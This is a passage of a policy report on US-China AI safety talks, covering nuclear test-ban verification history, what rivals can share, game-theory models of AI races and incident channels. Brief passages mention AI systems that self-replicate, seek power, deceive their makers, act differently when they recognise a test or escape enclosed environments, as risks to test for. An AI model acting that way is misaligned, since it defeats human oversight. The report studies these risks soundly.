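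Frequent summits keep AI on the agenda, but they don't replace a working group that meets whether or not the presidents do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in October that one good result from November would be turning the talks into "a structured ongoing dialogue". By that standard, the talks have achieved little after seven months, although CBS News reports that analysts valued the working groups set up in September.

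### How much to ask of the talks

Specialists disagree about what the dialogue should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both too ambitious for now. They would have technical experts from the two governments meet regularly to compare methods, without trading concessions. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects arms control as a framework at this stage, because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

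MacCarthy and Schonander borrow from Sheehan the idea of "parallel" action, in which each state adopts a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, whatever the other does. This would work well for protecting laboratories against theft or testing whether models could help terrorists. But it cannot produce a pause, because a pause is a stag hunt, in which each state wants to pause only if its rival does. Parallel exchange is best understood as preparation for harder bargains, and the history of nuclear test bans suggests how such preparation can go.

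### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In the spring of 1958, Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev agreed to let scientists study whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified, though neither had agreed to a ban. Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. James Fisk, a physicist and executive at Bell Laboratories, led the Americans, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet side.

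The experts discussed detecting explosions by their sound waves in the air, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves in the ground. They compared records and argued over each method's range. The Americans wanted more stations than the Soviets did, and they settled on 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten on ships. The experts estimated that this network would have a good chance of detecting explosions as small as five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb. Each year it would also record between 20 and 100 earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion that it could not identify as earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site.

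The conference prompted Eisenhower to offer, the day after it ended, to negotiate a test ban and suspend American tests for a year. Negotiations opened on October 31. After a few last Soviet tests, neither superpower tested again until September 1961.

The technical agreement did not last as long. The experts had based their estimates for underground explosions largely on Rainier, a single American test of 1.7 kilotons. New tests in Nevada that autumn showed that underground explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would be hard to tell apart from explosions. American scientists then calculated that a state could muffle an explosion about 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavity. Soviet officials saw the new data as an excuse to reopen a settled question. Another expert meeting in late 1959 ended with the two sides writing separate reports.

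Robert Gilpin, in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), argued that Washington had been naive to treat the conference as purely scientific. The number of stations, for instance, also determined how many foreigners would work on Soviet soil. Moscow's delegation included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, and the Americans had sent nobody comparable. In Geneva in 2024, the American side again came for a technical discussion and found the other side better prepared for a political one.

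The conference was still useful. It identified underground tests as the hard ones to detect, and the United States responded by funding a large programme of earthquake research. In 1963 the two superpowers and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect cheating from outside, but did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement might also have to begin with what states can already check. The other lesson is that experts should publish how uncertain their estimates are and agree in advance on how to revise them.

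### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The second case concerns a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The United States did not ratify it, and the Reagan administration suspected the Soviets of exceeding the cap. Much of the dispute was about how rock affected the measurements. Seismologists estimate a bomb's power from the size of its seismic waves, and the rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk carried those waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada. Anyone using the Nevada scale could therefore overestimate the power of a legal Soviet test by a factor of two or three.

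The Americans wanted to measure the power of nuclear explosions at the test site, using a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the power of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic measurement, which did not require foreigners near their weapons. In 1988 the two governments agreed to try both methods. On August 17 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each side also gave the other data on five of its past tests to help calibrate their seismic methods against known explosions.

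In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The experiment also created personal contacts. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists in Nevada, became Russia's atomic energy minister in 1992, and the two countries' weapons laboratories later worked together to secure Russian nuclear material.

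The experiment succeeded under easier conditions than AI offers. Leaders had already chosen the limit, and both sides agreed on what to measure and used the same unit, the kiloton, in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The AI dialogue has no agreed quantity to measure, so it is closer to the situation in 1958, when scientists had to work out what was measurable before politicians decided what to limit. The format is still worth copying. American and Chinese specialists could each test the same harmless model, exchange scores, and find out why the scores differ before anything important depends on them.

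### What rivals can share without arming each other

States have to decide what is safe to share in any such exchange. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of AI safety work against four risks: that cooperation makes AI more capable everywhere, helps the rival more than one's own state, exposes secrets, or gives a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Relative gain for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do damage |
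|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Unlikely | Avoidable if the checks cover only known facts | Possible, for example about chips or a site's security | A hidden flaw could let a state fake compliance |
| **Shared protocols** | Little, since they record existing practice | Minimal | Little, if sensitive topics are left out | None directly, but a state may bend standards to favour its companies |
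| **Infrastructure** | Possible, if others adapt it | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible, where it builds on national systems | Tampering, or misuse of shared computers |
| **Evaluations** | Only indirectly | Real, if testers share ways to draw out a model's full ability | High for cyberattack, low for bias or false content | Low for a shared set of questions, higher with access to models |

Verification is a good area for rivals to cooperate on because a check can confirm a claim without revealing anything new. For example, a method for proving how much compute went into a training run does not help anybody train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty's rules on sensors followed the same principle. Bucknall and colleagues add that rivals are more likely to trust a method if they develop it together. They suggest developing it in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws, so that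 neither side can hide one.

Protocols suit technical exchange between rival states because they contain only what everyone already knows. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and a standard for protecting the files that make up a trained model. States could agree on what the protection must achieve and keep their own defences secret. The weakness is political, since governments and companies have long used technical standards to win markets.

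These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the paper compares risks without weighing them against benefits. Topics also vary widely within each area. For example, some formal verification methods could uncover properties of a model that its developers did not know about.

By these criteria, the official agenda of 2026 is mixed. Defining serious incidents falls under protocols, one of the easier areas. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described falls under evaluations, where the most useful knowledge is often the most sensitive. For example, a good method for measuring how much a model can help a hacker can also be used to get that help. Sheehan's suggestions may be safer. He proposes that the two sides discuss how to test for loss of control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build enclosed environments that models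 can't escape. Bucknall and colleagues similarly find that evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI seems to carry less risk than evaluating the models themselves.

### Scientists talking without a mandate

Track two dialogue consists of talks between scientists, scholars or former officials who do not represent their governments. It can sometimes prepare the way for official talks on subjects that officials cannot yet discuss. In 1986, two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, a private American environmental group agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk. American scientists were working beside the Soviet test site that summer, although their own government wanted no part in it, and the project showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its soil.

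The best-known equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. At their first meeting, at Ditchley Park in Britain in October 2023, they called for governments to register the most capable models and for at least a third of AI research funding to go to safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or deceiving their makers about any of these. In Venice that September they proposed emergency agreements between states, a duty on developers to show that their systems are safe, and joint research on verification. In Shanghai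 in July 2025 they asked for red lines that others could verify.

The influence of these statements on policy is hard to prove. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the Seoul Ministerial Statement named deception and self-replication without human approval among the abilities that could pose severe risks, and China's 2025 framework also warns of self-replication. But AI companies were writing about the same dangers at the time, and China did not sign the Seoul statement. Their influence on research is easier to see. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as a reason to consider verification. However, some of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, so their favourable verdict is not independent.

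The participants also agree with one another more than their governments do, because people who doubt the danger seldom attend. Their statements show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on wording about loss of control, but not that either government would accept it, which is why Chan insists on official talks as well.

### Joint testing among friends

Government AI institutes have gone further than anyone else in testing models together, but China has not taken part. Their international network began in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It has since dropped the word "safety" from its name.

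For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial in which members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the result. In a second exercise, members tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. They also found that when another AI model did the marking, humans still had to check it. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents and the risks of leaked data, fraud and cyberattack.

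These results bear directly on the US-China talks. If close allies get different scores from the same model with the same questions, an American official should not read much into a Chinese score until specialists have compared their methods. Rivals could begin, as the institutes did, with subjects such as general knowledge and language, which reveal little about anyone's weapons. Chinese testers would have been well placed to help with Mandarin, one of the ten languages tested. MacCarthy and Schonander regret China's absence from the network. The network's members had an easier task than rivals would have, because they already share intelligence or trade closely and few of them compete at the frontier of AI.

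### Do talks help the rival?

The main objection to such talks is that they give a rival useful knowledge or time to prepare. Both can happen. A skilled tester may reveal how to get more out of a model by explaining how she tests it. The Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests while it was still negotiating in Geneva, then broke the moratorium with a long series that included the largest man-made explosion in history. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too, where commentators quoted in Asia Times say Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

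So far, though, talks can explain little of China's progress. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. Most of that narrowing came before Bessent's first AI talks with Chinese officials, who had far better sources of technical information in published research and the models themselves. The talks also did not bring Beijing relief from chip controls, which Washington tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

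Some former American officials reply that talks also help the United States understand China. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She asked whether Americans really wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

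The argument that talks can expose China's weaknesses may persuade Americans who think the talks are a gift to China. But it would also give Beijing a reason to leave its laboratory specialists at home again, because delegates who don't know about those weaknesses can't reveal them. Both governments will collect what information they can in any case. Specialists can limit the damage by agreeing on the questions beforehand and starting with models that are already public, about which neither side has much left to hide.

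## When knowing more about a rival makes a race safer, and when it does not

Theory only partly supports the assumption, made in most proposals for cooperation on AI, that a race becomes safer when rivals see more of each other through talks, joint tests and inspections. A state can stop without falling behind if it learns that its rival has stopped, but it may cut corners to stay ahead if it learns that its rival is close behind. The effect therefore depends on what a state learns, how quickly it does so, and what it already believed about its rival.

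### Learning how strong the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that information can be dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which every team loses everything.

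The race depends on enmity and on the teams' maximum possible ability, μ. *Enmity* is how much a team hates to lose, from 0, where it does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of μ determines how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. At μ = 2, the largest possible gap in ability is worth twice as much as giving up all precautions.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

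| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1, μ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **Enmity 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and a 30% chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where the laggard could win only by giving up safety altogether, and this leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

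When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and takes few risks, so the danger is high only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the danger is high whenever the two teams are close, however strong they are. The last row of the table shows an exception. A team that doesn't much mind losing gives up more readily once it sees that it is behind, so making capabilities public can reduce the danger when enmity is low and ability matters little.

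Armstrong and colleagues stress that a race is safest when no side knows anything about its own or its rivals' programmes, but governments can't choose to know nothing about their own. They can choose whether to tell the other side about them. Telling the other side adds less danger than knowing about their own programmes does, and it sometimes makes the race safer.

The result also depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and lets luck play a part. In its two-state model, a quantity called *decisiveness* sets how reliably a small lead produces a win. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and about 98% when it is 20.

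Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to sacrifice safety to win if they discover they are close. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and a narrow lead is worth less, so the first effect is larger. They illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress with the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued partly because it could not tell how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

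It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, as with much of the progress AI companies have made by enlarging their models. A race that depended on a new idea would leave more to luck. The United States and China seem to be close, judging by their best models' benchmark scores. An exact comparison would therefore probably confirm that they are close, which is the dangerous thing for them to learn. But each side can already test the other's released models, so the main remaining secret is what the companies have not released.

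Hostility matters as well as the size of the gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) analyses when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not deploy the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by Eoghan Stafford and others, in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A leader that proves it is far ahead might therefore reduce the risk if its rival is not very hostile, but increase it if the rival is.

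Governments that intend to compare capabilities might also do well to agree first on how to share the benefits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the Armstrong model a promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it has the same effect as lowering enmity. Suppose enmity is 1, firms pledge half the prize, and they consider the donations half as bad as a disaster. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then choose a safety level of 0.3 instead of 0.2. They also find that firms rarely want to withdraw the promise after learning who is ahead.

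### Learning that the rival has stopped

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. To pause on that condition, both men would need to know what their competitors were doing, which is different from knowing how capable they are.

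In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, there is some risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both.

A firm should stop advancing once the proportional gain in profits from the next step falls to the chance of disaster. If the step would raise profits by 8% and carries a 5% chance of disaster, the firm continues. If the chance of disaster is also 8%, it gains nothing by continuing. The firm assumes its rival will not advance, so it overestimates the gain.

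Under perfect transparency, each firm sees at once when the other stops, so no race goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it, make the same calculation and stop too. But the point may come late, when the risk is already high. In one example, working through the formulas gives a 22% chance of disaster when the firms share the market equally whatever they do. When market share depends on who is ahead, they can race on until the chance is 78%.

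A delay in learning that a rival has stopped weakens even that guarantee. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues for both. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, in which neither firm would gain by changing its own plan. If the delay is shorter, every race ends, but each firm would like to stop second, so both overshoot a little while waiting for the other. The expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

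So far both firms know that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival may be a type that never stops. Trust here is the probability that the rival is willing to stop at all. They use an example in which racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average, and in which stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If news of a stop takes two units to arrive on average, there are three zones:

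- *Low trust*, below about 9%: both firms race until disaster in every stable outcome.
- *Medium trust*, from 9% to 17%: the firms may stop together at once, or race until disaster. Either outcome is stable.
- *High trust*, above 17%: stopping first is worth the gamble, so two willing firms will probably stop. At 50% trust, the chance that they both race on forever is at most about 4%.

These percentages are low only because the example makes racing so much worse than stopping. The more surprising result concerns the speed of detection. If trust stays at about 8%, shorter delays have these effects:

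| Average time to learn that the rival has stopped | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Both stop together at once, or both race until disaster |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Both race until disaster |
| Less than 0.56 units | Stopping first can be worthwhile, so restraint becomes possible again |

When a firm is slow to learn whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof is very risky, so it may as well stop on the agreed date and hope the rival does too. Faster news makes waiting less risky, which tempts each firm to keep racing until it sees the other stop. If both wait, neither stops. When news is faster still, a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow almost immediately. But at this level of trust, the chance that two willing firms race on could still be as high as 30%, even with instant detection.

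This is a good reason not to assume that better monitoring always helps. If two governments had agreed to pause on a fixed date, adding inspections could do harm if they made it easy for each side to wait for the other to stop, but were too slow to reassure whichever side stopped first. However, the result depends on particular payoffs and on a stop being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can restart, the limit on how far a race goes no longer holds, but the threat of restarting could also persuade rivals to stop earlier.

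### Capabilities hidden inside the laboratory

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies pacing, which Amodei publicly called for in September 2026. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm moves ahead of safety research.

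They find three regions of risk. When the disaster rate is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate rates, both racing and pacing are stable, so the firms are in something like a stag hunt. When the rate is high, pacing remains stable but unconditional racing does not. The boundaries depend on how fast safety research moves. In their examples, the middle region covers disaster rates from 0.5 to 1.0 if safety advances at half a racing firm's speed, and from 0.1 to 0.2 if it advances at 90% of that speed. Faster safety research makes pacing stable at a much lower disaster rate because the firms give up less by moving only as fast as safety does.

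All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. In practice, a company uses new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that breaks the agreement can race throughout the lag while its rival is still pacing, and it keeps the lead it gained even if the rival then races too.

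The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on how great the danger is. The table applies the paper's formula, assuming that safety advances at half speed and that the disaster rate stays constant once capabilities are ahead of safety. In one unit of time, a racing firm can multiply its profits about sevenfold if its rival stands still.

| Disaster rate | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
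|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.7 | 0.20 units |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units |
| 1.0 or more | Pacing can survive any lag |

Hidden capabilities therefore matter most in the middle region, where the danger is serious but not overwhelming. At a disaster rate of 0.7, keeping models secret for half a unit of time would make pacing impossible, although both companies would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR work in-house. This would shorten the period of secrecy without requiring anyone to slow their releases.

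The Armstrong model reaches a different conclusion about knowing a rival's capability because its teams choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, so they can use the information only to judge how hard they must compete. In a race that continues over time, a firm can use the same information to punish a rival that speeds up, and the prospect of punishment can deter the rival. Information about capability is therefore more useful after an agreement than before one. The lag model assumes that internal models cause no danger until the firm deploys them. If they can do harm inside the laboratory, secrecy is riskier than the table suggests.

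### Warnings that give away progress

Warnings about hazards seem to be the easiest kind of information to defend sharing, because they help others protect themselves, but competitors read them too, as Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. When Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders would repair their software, it also revealed to other companies that such a model was possible. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and Ding says that public records can't show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's plans. But news of a rival's progress can make a laboratory move quickly. OpenAI has reported that it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

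In the model, a developer finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning proves the hazard but says nothing directly about how advanced the developer is. A rival sees the warning and chooses whether to speed up its own research. The result depends on these numbers, which are chosen for illustration:

- *q* = 0.6 is the chance that a developer with proof of a hazard is advanced.
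- *u* = 0.4 is how sure the rival must be that the developer is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile.
- If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and a less advanced one loses 1.
- *b* = 1 is what a developer gains from warning, mainly because defenders then make an accident less likely.
- *C* = 5 is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Each developer's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5.

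If the rival never sped up, both kinds of developer would warn equally often. Then 60% of warnings would come from advanced developers, which is above the rival's threshold of 40%, so the rival would want to speed up. But if it sped up more than a third of the time, advanced developers would expect to lose more than they gained by warning, so none would warn, and the rival would no longer have a reason to speed up.

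At the balance point, exactly 40% of warnings come from advanced developers, which happens when the rival speeds up after about 22% of warnings. An advanced developer then warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 1 − (3 × 0.22), or about 0.35, which is about 7% of the range of possible costs from 0 to 5. A less advanced developer warns if the cost is below about 0.78, or about 16% of the range. Advanced developers, whose warnings matter most, are therefore less than half as likely to warn. With these numbers, it is also possible that no developer warns, if they all expect a warning to make the rival speed up for certain, although Ding argues that a sensible rival would not react that way.

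One remedy is to reward developers for warning, but this can also speed up the race. Suppose a subsidy raises *b* from 1 to 1.5. Out of every 1,000 dangerous findings, those that lead to warnings rise from about 104 to 157, but those that make the rival speed up also rise, from about 23 to 51. The share of warnings that come from advanced developers stays at 40%, so an official who looked only at the warnings would see that there were more of them but not that the race had become faster.

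Adding a confidential channel improves the outcome in this model. Suppose a developer can report to defenders without its rival finding out, but gains slightly less than from a public warning (0.9 instead of 1). The rival then speeds up after only about 3% of public warnings. Advanced developers report 18% of their findings instead of 7%, a little over half of them confidentially. Less advanced developers report 19% instead of 16%.

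Ding also shows that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of accidents as long as the developer's only reward is a safer world, because a developer that fears an accident won't send a warning that does more harm than good. A subsidy removes that safeguard. In the paper's example, warnings slightly reduce accident risk under a smaller reward but slightly increase it when the reward is large enough. Adding a confidential channel to the smaller reward makes the reduction more than six times as large.

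All this follows only if dangerous findings are a sign of progress. If advanced and less advanced developers were equally likely to make them, the rival would learn from a warning only that the technology is dangerous, and would have less reason to speed up than before. A warning about a flaw in an old or widely copied model is close to this case.

### What people do when they can see each other

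Two sources offer evidence on how people behave in a race, though neither compares a transparent race with a secret one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on an online game with 338 participants. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned more. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points.

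Unsafe choices increased the chance that the winner would lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that chance reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The players could see each other's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, so the race was almost completely transparent.

Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

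The finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first moves. For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being ahead did not make another unsafe choice less likely.

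The experiment suggests that seeing a rival's conduct can spread recklessness as easily as restraint. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so nobody had to fear a disaster caused by the other player. The players were also individuals playing for small sums. The researchers found the main patterns after the fact, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

Simulation games come closer to politics but are less controlled. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the experience of three people who ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams, usually of two or three people, played technology companies and governments, including those of the United States and China. Each turn, they chose policies and divided up their research effort before they knew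 the other teams' choices, and they could keep either choice secret.

Spying was widespread, and the theft of AI models or technical secrets was among the most common events in the games. Players struggled to trust one another even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety, and deception was common. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in private. Sometimes a side that saw it was losing used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

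These games suggest that a rival's secrets seldom stay secret and that information gained by spying does little to build trust, but they can't show how often any of this would happen in reality. The three organisers helped to design the game, decided the results of many moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games, and many of the players came from groups already worried about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

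### Applying the models to states

Most of these models describe firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but only if several conditions hold.

The two governments would have to agree roughly on the danger. In the models, all firms know the same disaster rate, but Washington and Beijing may not even share an estimate. A government that thinks AI is safe would behave like the type that never stops, even if it were rational. Proof that it was still racing would discourage its rival from slowing down. Information about hazards could help more than information about conduct, because it might change the government's mind.

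States would also have to value AI roughly as firms value profits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms grow richer when both advance, which is why they refuse to pace when the danger is low. A state that cared only about its strength relative to its rival would gain nothing from a mutual advance. Adjusting the formulas for that removes the region in which only racing is stable, so pacing can hold even when the danger is small. Racing is still stable over most of the same range, so such states would need assurance about each other more than they would need to fear the danger.

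A government would have to know what its own companies are doing and be able to stop them. In most versions of these models, the players know their own position, but a state that can't see inside its laboratories may not know its own. It might promise restraint in good faith while one of its companies broke the promise.

Finally, firms in the models can only speed up or slow down in response to a rival, but a state can also attack. If a government learned that its rival was months from a decisive advantage, it might use sabotage or force, as some players did in the simulation games. Accurate knowledge can also prevent an attack, if the government learns that its rival is further from success than it feared.

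The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 delivers warnings to the rival government, whereas Ding's confidential channel works because it keeps them from the rival. An incident channel could still keep the news from the public and from competing companies, but it can't stop the other government from inferring how far the sender has got.

### What to share, and what to hold back

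Governments can also share safety methods, or techniques for keeping AI under control. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety research makes pacing stable at lower levels of danger, so a leader may benefit from giving away a good method. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a similar bargain, named after the UN's nuclear agency, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals. Such sharing is harder with AI because some safety methods also make it more capable.

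The table sets out what the models and experiments imply for each kind of information.

| What a state learns | When it helps | When it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| **How capable the rival is** | The rivals are far apart and not too hostile, or they have an agreement and need to catch cheating early | The rivals are close, a small lead decides the race, and they have no agreement |
| **That a hazard exists** | The government underestimates the danger, or defenders can act on the warning | The warning also reveals that the sender is ahead |
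| **How to make AI safer** | The method lets safety keep up with capabilities | The method also makes AI more capable |
| **Whether the rival has stopped** | News arrives fast enough for a state to risk stopping first | Trust is low, and news is fast enough to make waiting attractive but too slow to reward the first to stop |

The case for sharing is strongest for safety methods that do not add capability. News that a rival has stopped is the most valuable information for a mutual pause, because no state can stay in one for long without it. Information about capability needs the most care before an agreement exists, although the evidence for this is almost entirely theoretical.

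A single disclosure often contains more than one kind of information. If American testers tell their Chinese counterparts that a model can break into a power company's network, they warn China and also reveal how capable American AI is. They could instead describe the weakness in the network and how to repair it, without saying which model found it, how quickly or at what cost. China could then protect its own power companies while learning less about how far ahead the Americans were.

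## Warning each other of AI incidents

An incident channel is an agreed route by which one government tells another about a serious AI event. A warning helps the other government protect its own hospitals or banks and makes it less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Setting up the channel is easy, but it is harder to make sure that information gets from a company's engineers to a foreign official who understands it.

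### From detection to follow-up

The first people to notice an AI incident will usually be engineers, either at the company that runs the system or at the organisation it harms. An engineer who sees an agent doing something nobody asked for may take it for a bug or a human hacker. Companies therefore need to keep records of what their agents do, and staff need a clear definition of an incident so they know when to raise the alarm. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh, July 2026) proposes a definition for use between the two governments. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, do not count.

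The developer then has to tell its own government, which requires a legal duty, a deadline and an office to receive the report. In the United States, individual states have written most of these rules. New York gives companies about 72 hours to report, while California allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Those reports go to state officials, so someone must pass them on to the federal government. China's rules on major cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours and operators of critical infrastructure one hour.

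Next, an official has to decide whether to tell the rival. If the president must approve every warning, warnings will be delayed while lawyers and intelligence agencies argue over them. The two governments could instead agree on a threshold above which a duty officer sends a short first notice without asking for approval.

Incident warnings need a standard form. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, suggests that each warning cover the nature of the failure, whether it is contained, its impact and the planned follow-up. It also suggests including a model card, a document that describes the AI model. A first warning could leave out the model card, since the card would tell the rival more about the sender's technology than about the danger.

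The receiving government must then interpret the message. Karson and Koh point out that the existing lines between Washington and Beijing lack experts who can judge how serious an AI incident is. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Each side therefore needs to name specialists who are always on call, and to promise to ask questions before it acts.

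Follow-up includes updates, an all-clear and a later review of what went wrong. The two sides should agree beforehand on what the receiver may do with a warning. The receiver will want to alert its own power companies, but it might also tell its AI developers or the press, and a sender that doesn't know who will be told will say less.

Reporting deadlines for companies and governments also have to be compatible. The memo proposes that governments warn each other within 48 hours of an incident. A company with 72 hours to report could obey the law and still make its government miss that deadline. Even 48 hours is slow for software that can act in seconds, which is a reason to send the first notice before anyone knows the cause.

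### What the two governments have made public

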